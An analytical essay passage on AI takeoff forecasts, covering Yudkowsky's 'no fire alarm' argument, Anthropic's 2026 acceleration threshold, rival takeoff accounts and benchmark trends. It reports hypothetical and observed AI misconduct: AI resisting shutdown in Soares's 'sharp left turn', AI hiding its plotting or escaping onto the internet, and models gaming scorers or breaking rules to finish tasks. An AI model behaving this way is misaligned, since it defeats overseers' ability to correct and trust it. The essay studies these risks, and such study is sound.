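So the takeover threshold is where the danger begins, but people could confirm that AI had crossed it only by watching an attempt succeed. General competence may be easier to see, though in 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people wouldn't agree on when AI had reached that either. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. In later versions, students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

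The students looked at each other to find out whether this was an emergency, but saw only other people trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky claimed that there will never be such an alarm for AGI, because every sign before its arrival will be open to argument. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. AlphaGo's victory at Go looked to him more like a warning sign, because its methods were more general, but anyone could say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

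Even inventors may not foresee their own breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw one three years later. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

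One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive like this, a forecaster can be reasonable and still be unable to give any warning.

A 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cites supports the point about disagreement. In it, 352 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the answer was 121 years. Another reader suspected that the order of the questions caused most of the difference, since the second group had first given dates for a series of harder and harder jobs. Either way, the researchers had no firm estimate in mind.

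Yudkowsky's essay has been largely right that observers would disagree about when AGI had arrived. He predicted that some scientists would believe in AGI only when an AI impressed them in conversation, and he thought AGI would already have arrived by then. A commenter on the essay later asked whether ChatGPT, which did seem smart in conversation, was therefore an AGI, or whether the impression was wrong. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that people might date AGI's arrival to his company's new model, while over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

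Yudkowsky was less accurate about the embarrassment. He wrote that people would never, before the end, be able to act on the approach of AGI without fear of looking foolish. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly warned that AI might outrun human control. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. People still disagree about the danger, but many now speak about it publicly, though this may not be enough. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's closing warning that people who wait for certainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

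One comment on the essay suggested that an agreed signal might work even if it were somewhat arbitrary, as long as people had trained to respond to it. People leave the building when an alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood. AI companies have tried something like this by writing down in advance which developments would count as dangerous and what they will do when one occurs.

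### A line drawn in advance

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

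The line concerns the speed of progress, not general competence or the power to take control. It is much better defined than either, yet people disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim in August that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the line hadn't been crossed by then.

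Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, compared its separate estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled with the policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold, and Anthropic said the same four days later.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on the line |
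|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | The speed-up is less than twofold |
| 2 November | Anthropic, amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic has apparently crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic, safety document for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
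| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it |

The last two rows can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The news appeared in the document offering Anthropic's shares to investors, perhaps because a company selling shares has to disclose its risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

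Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Its first prospectus, in October, warned that it might not identify a big acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. If test scores are so noisy that a model has to be four months ahead of the old trend before anyone believes the pace has changed, a doubling of the pace would take four months to detect, because the lead grows by one month every month. By then the company would have made eight months' worth of progress at the old rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

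If a company acts early, outsiders can't check its decision. The filing leaves out which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several readings anyway. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic therefore had to rely on judgement even with all the data.

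Commercial interests might push that judgement the other way. In August the blogger thezvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model crossed a line in an apparently harmless way would change the line or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic instead announced a crossing that it had not yet observed, and it deserves some credit for this. But it had also reduced what a crossing would require of it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, its earlier policy would have required it to stop training if a model reached a particular threshold, unless it was certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because its competitors weren't bound by anything similar.

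Crossing the threshold now mostly leads to closer monitoring. Zinner lists plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and check alignment systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

By the end of November the company had gone somewhat further. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't far enough along by then. New models that advance the frontier may not work on their successors for their first 14 days, except on safety, and Amodei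 wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

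## What each account of sudden takeoff predicts beforehand

A takeoff can be sudden because AI improves very fast, or because it jumps to a level we would not expect from the earlier trend, which is called a *discontinuity*. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

If some measure of AI ability doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year, probably too fast for any government to respond. But anyone who plotted the first three months on a logarithmic scale could have predicted the rest by extending a straight line. Now suppose ability doubles only every ten years, until a system appears that is two doublings ahead. That jump equals twenty years of progress at once, but if growth then returns to its old pace, AI could still need another century to get far beyond people.

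The usual labels blur this difference. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to the research group AI Impacts. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth in history, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

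Even careful readers confuse "continuous" with "slow". A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reasoned that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people several chances to get alignment right. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies by citing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Their scenario extends existing trends until machines improve themselves and, in one ending, kill everyone.

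### A missing ingredient

Some people expect a sudden takeoff because they think present AI lacks something essential. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth as expecting abilities to jump sharply once someone builds AGI. Yudkowsky's main evidence is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. In a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he added that natural selection changes only a few genes at a time, so AI developers might also need only a small change to reach a similar core of generality.

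The most detailed version is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes thinks language models will never be able to do what groups of people do without help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year. He argues that some algorithm can, because the human brain does. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and learns nearly everything from scratch, and the design of the whole brain fits into a small genome. That design evolved on the savannah, and people later used the same kind of brain to build computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning method for general intelligence that nobody has found yet.

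Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, even for training. He guesses that getting from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. In calendar time, Byrnes expects it to take two years at most, and he wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

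This odd shape arises because language models start by imitating human text. They become useful early and then, he thinks, run into the limits of what people have written. The new kind would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so it would look worthless next to a language model for most of its development. By the time it could do something language models can't, it would already have solved the hard part, and extra speed, size and copies would quickly carry it past human level, even if it never improved itself.

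Byrnes expects the world before takeoff to be much like the present one. Language models get better and cheaper, and people take them for granted. The new kind of AI earns little or nothing, and its developers may still be testing it when it becomes superintelligent. He expects it to scheme and deceive far more readily than language models do, so their good behaviour would be little evidence of how the new AI would behave.

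One objection is that if something so powerful existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that such late discoveries are rare but cites wheels on suitcases as an example. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, and says its proof might still be elegant. The proof found in 2026 is huge, so it gives his example little support.

A better objection is that a clumsy version of the new AI could make up for its faults by running fast and in many copies, and so be useful well before it was brilliant. Byrnes answers that progress would then be smooth only if some bottleneck let the AI do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. But few people predicted which weaknesses would hold language models back, so his failure to name a bottleneck is weak evidence that there won't be any.

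Yudkowsky committed to less. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked him whether, around 2008 to 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. "Not especially", he answered, according to the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), because his model didn't normally give him such predictions. When pressed, he offered one guess. Ngo thought it would be strange if AI without general intelligence became better at research than people of low intelligence but stalled before it reached Einstein's level, since all people have much the same brain. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stall below both levels. AI systems now settle famous conjectures, so either his guess was wrong or those systems are already general.

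A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* suggested that if a sharp threshold exists, it might be so low that AI crossed it long ago, in which case people could study dangerous systems now. The commenter also noted that logic, strategy games and language had each seemed to require a core of generality until engineers built systems that handled them without one.

### Soares's sharp left turn

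A jump in ability would be more alarming if alignment didn't keep up, and Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that it won't. He expects some team to build an AI whose skills suddenly carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, while the good conduct it learned in training does not carry over. He calls this the *sharp left turn*.

He argues that an AI learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different training tasks, because accuracy is useful everywhere. He thinks nothing comparable moves an AI's goals towards what people want. He, too, points to evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but did not stop them from inventing birth control.

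Soares describes a fictional company, OpenMind, whose AI follows instructions in plain English, lets designated characters remove it from its games, avoids strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI becomes truly general, it starts to resist shutdown because being shut down would interfere with whatever goals it has. It doesn't have to improve itself for this to happen, just as humans surpassed other animals without rewriting their own brains.

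He therefore expects measures of alignment to improve in the years before the turn. He wrote that a language model's skill with moral questions was not much evidence either way, and said so early so that nobody could later accuse him of making excuses. That is fair, but it means good scores can't help decide between his view and the optimists', because both predict them. He admitted that most of the advance warning he expected had already arrived, so people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. He would change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence well, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't say exactly which thresholds.

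Other researchers claim the opposite, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. One argument is that recognising a good outcome is easier than bringing one about, so an AI might understand what people value before it could do much harm. Byrnes's review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will act on its own and how much people will supervise it. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

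### AI that speeds up AI research

A takeoff can also be fast without a missing ingredient, if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, then take about four and a half years. The first five take 40 months, the next five take 13, and the tenth takes about seven weeks. Progress accelerates throughout but never jumps. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, the same gain would take 26 years. The speed of takeoff depends on whether help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of further progress.

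Takeoff researcher Tom Davidson built a much fuller model of this process. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an explanation on Astral Codex Ten, gives his central estimate as three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, shows that the answer depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train AGI, which nobody knows. His main estimate is 10³⁶ operations with the methods of 2020. If it took 10³¹, he would give a 40% chance to a takeoff of less than a year and 70% to one of less than three years. He expects the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year unless people choose to go slower.

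Forecasts from models like this can change a lot without new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's earlier median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research rather than new evidence.

On this account, AI's share of research work should rise first, and the pace of progress should rise after it. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic this autumn fits that pattern. If AI did most of the research while progress continued at the old rate, that would count against the account. The account gives no firm forecast for the economy, because Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast they change the world, which depends more on people's decisions to use AI. For example, a company might keep its best systems for its own research.

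### Smooth progress with abrupt effects

Ability might also grow smoothly while its effects jump. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, which was close to working an hour before it did. In a reactor, each neutron releases an average of *k* new ones. When *k* is 0.9, a single neutron leads to ten in all, and when *k* is 0.99, to a hundred. Just above 1, the number grows without limit, though the design has barely changed.

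Yudkowsky thinks an AI's behaviour could change suddenly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would do nothing, to avoid exposure, while one that could hide everything might act. The economy might give no warning either. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because approval and delivery take nearly all the time. He expects growth to stay on trend until an AI can bypass such obstacles, and then expects everyone to die at once.

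The same pattern can appear in economic growth, without any deaths. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Total growth would be only 4.4% in the fifth year, then 12% in the eighth and 30% in the tenth. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point and adds that a steady advance might therefore fail Christiano's test. If AI's production grew tenfold each year, for example, total growth would go from 4% to 12% to 80% to over 400% in successive years. The first one-year doubling of output would begin before any four-year doubling was complete, although AI had stayed on its trend. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to measuring takeoff by economic growth.

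Ngo reasonably replied that people will do whatever AI can't, so its usefulness should rise gradually. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for humans only because no other species was there to teach it to them. Yudkowsky answered that people would build industries around the one thing AI did better, but would then take the profits and stop there.

AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* says AI could take over the world "without a step change in anything" but considers this less likely. It finds none of the arguments for sudden progress compelling, but adds that it is probably missing something, since many people who have thought about the subject disagree.

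Yudkowsky gave his most specific forecast about behaviour in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work. They divided the path into a slide (a period of rapid gains in ability), an edge, and a fall into runaway improvement. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that, somewhere on this path, an AI would plot openly before realising that it should hide this. The open plotting would then stop, and its developers would credit their latest training method. He also thought an AI about to be replaced by a new model might escape onto the internet early, though he said this sounded like a film.

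This makes a fall in bad behaviour, such as the drop in violations from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, ambiguous. But Yudkowsky forecasts open plots to take over, and when those models broke rules, it was mostly to finish tasks.

### Gradual takeoff

The case for a gradual takeoff goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. He expected progress to come from many small improvements that spread between competitors, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead. He also expected the first AIs in such a takeoff to be copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano later made the argument without assuming brain copies. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

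In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano bases his case against sudden takeoff on two claims, that it is easier to build a worse version of something and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expects annual economic growth to pass through 30% before it reaches 3,000%, and superintelligence to arrive in a world that AI has already radically changed. He thinks nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to gradual progress in the history of technology, and writes that he would be persuaded if the arguments for a sudden leap in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for one in nuclear weapons.

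He answers most rival arguments by saying that a weaker version will come first. Before an AI can improve itself quickly, a worse AI will do so more slowly, and before someone scales up a model, someone else will have trained a smaller one. He takes the argument from chimpanzees more seriously. Evolution, he replies, never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies will make every AI as useful as they can, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

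Yudkowsky thinks the second claim is clearly false in other cases. He argues that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. The Wright brothers example fits both men's views, because aircraft improved gradually after the first flight. Much of the dispute is about whether language models are already a poor first version of general AI, as Christiano supposes, or a different kind of machine, as Byrnes supposes.

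### The predictions side by side

| | Trend in abilities | The economy | AI in research | How models behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ingredient | Smooth for existing AI; the new kind stays obscure, then leaps | No boom | A helpful tool | Tells us little about the new kind, which schemes far more |
| AI speeds up AI research | Smooth but steeper and steeper | No firm forecast | AI does a growing share, then nearly all | Warning signs, which developers may ignore |
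| Smooth progress, abrupt effects | Smooth | Near trend until very late | No firm forecast | Perhaps open plotting, then apparent good conduct |
| Gradual takeoff | Smooth | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | A large and visible part | Many failures, smaller ones first |
| Sharp left turn | Skills suddenly carry over to distant fields | No firm forecast | Needs no self-improvement | Alignment scores improve, then good conduct collapses |

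The abilities column is the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because abilities could improve smoothly for a long time under any of them. The economy column is much better for telling the gradual account from the missing-ingredient account.

### What a smooth decade is worth

Suppose a smooth decade is 90% likely if takeoff will be gradual and 60% likely if an ingredient is missing. The lower figure would make sense if there were a one-in-three chance that someone would find the ingredient during the decade and end the smooth progress. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 in favour of gradual takeoff, so a smooth decade would raise a person's probability of gradual takeoff from 50% to 60%. A second would raise it to 69%.

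Smooth progress is strong evidence only against views on which it was unlikely. Someone who claimed that AI advances only in great leaps, for example, might have given a smooth decade a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 18, and ten smooth years would lower the probability of that claim from 50% to about 5%.

In 2025 Byrnes guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, so the smooth progress since then is almost no evidence against his account. It would count against his account if language models replaced human researchers or transformed the economy before the new kind of AI arrived, because he ruled out both.

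Christiano and Byrnes argued over what the fast view predicts before takeoff when yearly revenue from large AI models was approaching $1 billion. Christiano supposed that on this view, AI's revenue before takeoff could stop anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with an equal chance for each of the six tenfold steps. Passing $1 billion would rule out two of the six steps and multiply the odds of a gradual takeoff by 1.5, and passing $100 billion would multiply them by 3. Byrnes replied that he had made no such forecast. He said that conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody counts that against it. Christiano answered that a sudden takeoff requires that earlier AI has not already transformed the world, so there must be some level of impact before takeoff that Byrnes thought unlikely.

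I think Christiano is right about the principle and Byrnes is right about the first billion dollars. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so hardly anyone doubted that AI could earn a billion. The evidence should get much stronger as AI's economic impact approaches the level that Byrnes's view rules out. He could accept an impact as large as the internet's, but a few years of 20% growth driven by language models would be very hard for him to explain.

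### How much a longer takeoff would help

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* warned that AI smarter than people would be an unprecedented catastrophe. One commenter agreed that the danger was serious but objected that the essay assumed a very fast takeoff without arguing for it. If AIs roughly as good as people existed for several years first, developers would have time to study them, and perhaps put them to work on safety, before far stronger ones arrived. The commenter thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

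A MIRI staff member asked whether this changed what anyone should do, and thought people who planned around the window were too sure of its shape. The commenter compared this to warning that America will be invaded on the east coast when the west coast is just as likely. The advice to enlarge the army might be the same either way, but readers couldn't judge the warning properly. Yudkowsky held that even a slow takeoff ends in a first test that people must survive.

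The factor of three is one person's judgement, but it helps to show how evidence of smooth progress can change a risk estimate. Suppose a takeover is 60% likely after a sudden takeoff and 20% likely after a gradual one, and someone thinks both kinds of takeoff are equally likely. Their overall estimate of takeover risk is 40%. The smooth decade in the example, which raised the chance of a gradual takeoff from 50% to 60%, lowers that estimate to 36%.

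The effect would be smaller still for Yudkowsky and Soares. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that they limited the AI's ability to improve itself in their book's story to show that their argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. It compares the situation to having one chance to deflect an asteroid, however much people have learned from earlier space flights.

A sudden danger may be easier to prevent in one respect, because it has a clear threshold, unlike climate change. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares it to the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. It guesses, from very few examples, that people would halt a project if they could see that it was about to cross the threshold and had clear arguments that it was dangerous. On Byrnes's account, they couldn't see which project was about to cross it, because he expects researchers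 with toy models and a few chips to do the decisive work. Once the method is known, he thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could use it.

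## How the record of progress compares with those predictions

In October 2017, DeepMind announced a result that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about takeoff for nine years, could each compare with his own view. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned partly from games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and was stronger than any person after three days of playing against itself. It also had a simpler design, with one neural network instead of two.

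Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success in his favour. ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly outgrowing everything around it.) As he understood Hanson, no AI could gain ability quickly because it would need knowledge people had built up over centuries and specialised parts from many companies. But DeepMind discarded all human knowledge of Go, and the program got better. Computer Go also went from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he lost money betting against AlphaGo, because the gains came faster than even he expected.

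Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that simple tools such as sorting methods and linear regression had long beaten people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more of them. He doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he repeated his older view that big advances are rare. He added that the complexity of the strongest *broad* systems would be better evidence.

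Such systems now exist. Language models handle thousands of kinds of task with one fairly uniform design, and companies have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them longer. By Hanson's own test this favours Yudkowsky, who later wrote that even he had not expected so little complexity to be enough. He added that AI might therefore pass human level through scaling alone and stay short of superintelligence for a while, which would be a less sudden takeoff than the one he defended in 2008. Hanson has done better on whether one project would leave the others behind. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level. AlphaGo Zero was fair evidence that a simple method can take AI a long way, but weak evidence that the final advances will be sudden.

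### The olympiad forecasts

Each year the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six hard problems for the world's best school students. In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on that events would soon settle. The best they found was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the IMO. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later gave the final figures.

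| Event at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI performs at gold-medal level | under 8% | over 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | under 4% | no figure |

The developers had to finish the AI before the contest, and it had to work within the contest's time limits. "Hardest" usually meant the sixth problem. The two men had left it unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano asked for the earlier date in his comments on a betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

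In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with 35 points out of 42. Days earlier, the prediction market price for this outcome had fallen to about 26% because nobody had heard of a serious attempt. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog quoted a statement in which OpenAI stressed that its system was a general language model, not a program built for formal mathematics. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

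Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold was about twice as likely as Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally as forecasters would now trust Yudkowsky two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. One commenter thought a ratio of 2 gave far too much weight to a forecast that neither man had spent long on, and suggested 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

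How much to trust a forecaster is a separate question from how likely a sudden takeoff is. Christiano wrote beforehand that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He would have taken it as evidence that progress depends more on concentrated engineering effort and social obstacles than on smooth scaling. He also said the update should be smaller if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, and both systems failed to solve that problem, the sixth.

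His reason is weaker still because the winning systems came from the companies' main line of general models, in a field that had by then attracted heavy investment. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems more fitting, which would raise a probability of 30% to 34%. The result is better evidence that powerful AI will come early. Christiano expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and nothing about the medal undercuts that.

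Christiano recognised that the bet was also a poor test of their main disagreement. Yudkowsky had named events that he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano didn't expect the training run until after people had faced the danger. They could not find an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and whose outcome would be known in time.

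### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Some researchers thought they had already seen sudden jumps in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Extending the curve for the smaller versions would not have predicted this. Perhaps a further tenfold increase in size could just as suddenly give a model a dangerous ability.

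In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Most of the tasks gave no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right and gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets the whole sum right 3% of the time. Its score rises to 17% at 70% accuracy per digit, 59% at 90%, and 95% at 99%, so the score appears to jump even though accuracy per digit improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under only two scoring rules of this kind, and that much of the abruptness vanished when they gave partial credit.

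Later work partly supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring, so some of the thresholds are real. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models. In some cases this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it.

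General measures improve smoothly while particular skills can arrive abruptly, though researchers who look for a skill in smaller models can sometimes predict it. This best fits the account in which smooth progress has abrupt effects. Partial-credit scoring helps with forecasting, but a hacker who has 90% of a password correct is still locked out. The record gives little support to the missing-ingredient account, which requires a jump across nearly all abilities at once. This evidence should change our relative confidence in the accounts only slightly, perhaps by a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or 1.3, because all of them allow for jumps on single tasks.

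### What the main measures show

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, lets the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 update, puts the doubling time for the most recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time in METR's current fit for models since 2023 as 129 days, or sevenfold growth a year.

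The time-horizon measure is nearing its upper limit. As of October 2026, the last entry in Metavert's table is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, before correcting a statistical mistake. If the trend has held since, December's best models can do tasks of around 60 hours, but several newer models have no published horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring.

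The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many more kinds of test. Its statistical model estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and gives each AI the ability score that best explains its results. Epoch AI scales comparable indices so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November.

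GPT-5 came out in August 2025. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the best model 15 months later would have scored about 167 or 168, so Fable 5.2 is nearly half a year ahead of the trend. Progress since GPT-5 has averaged about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier pace. That average slightly overstates recent progress because the period ends on a record score, but it suggests faster progress rather than a sudden jump.

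FrontierMath, Epoch's set of unpublished mathematics problems, seems at first to show the opposite. On its hardest tier the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Percentages exaggerate changes in the middle of a scale. If the odds of solving a problem had grown by 61% every month, the score would have gone from 5% to 26% after four months, 59% after seven, 86% after ten and 98% after fourteen. Somebody who looked only in July 2025 and September 2026 would see a very large jump, despite the constant growth rate. The real scores may not have followed this path, but the two endpoints alone can't rule it out. A test whose best score is 97.6% is also no help in measuring further progress.

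Smooth curves like these do little to distinguish the gradual account from the missing-ingredient account, since both predict them. The steeper slope on two of the measures is mild evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, though more money and better methods could also steepen a curve. None of these tests measures whether good conduct keeps up with ability, so they aren't evidence for or against Soares's sharp left turn.

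### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR found that in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20% longer on their tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why METR could not simply repeat the experiment with newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones who valued the tools most, which would make the speed-up look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't time people reliably when they ran several agents at once.

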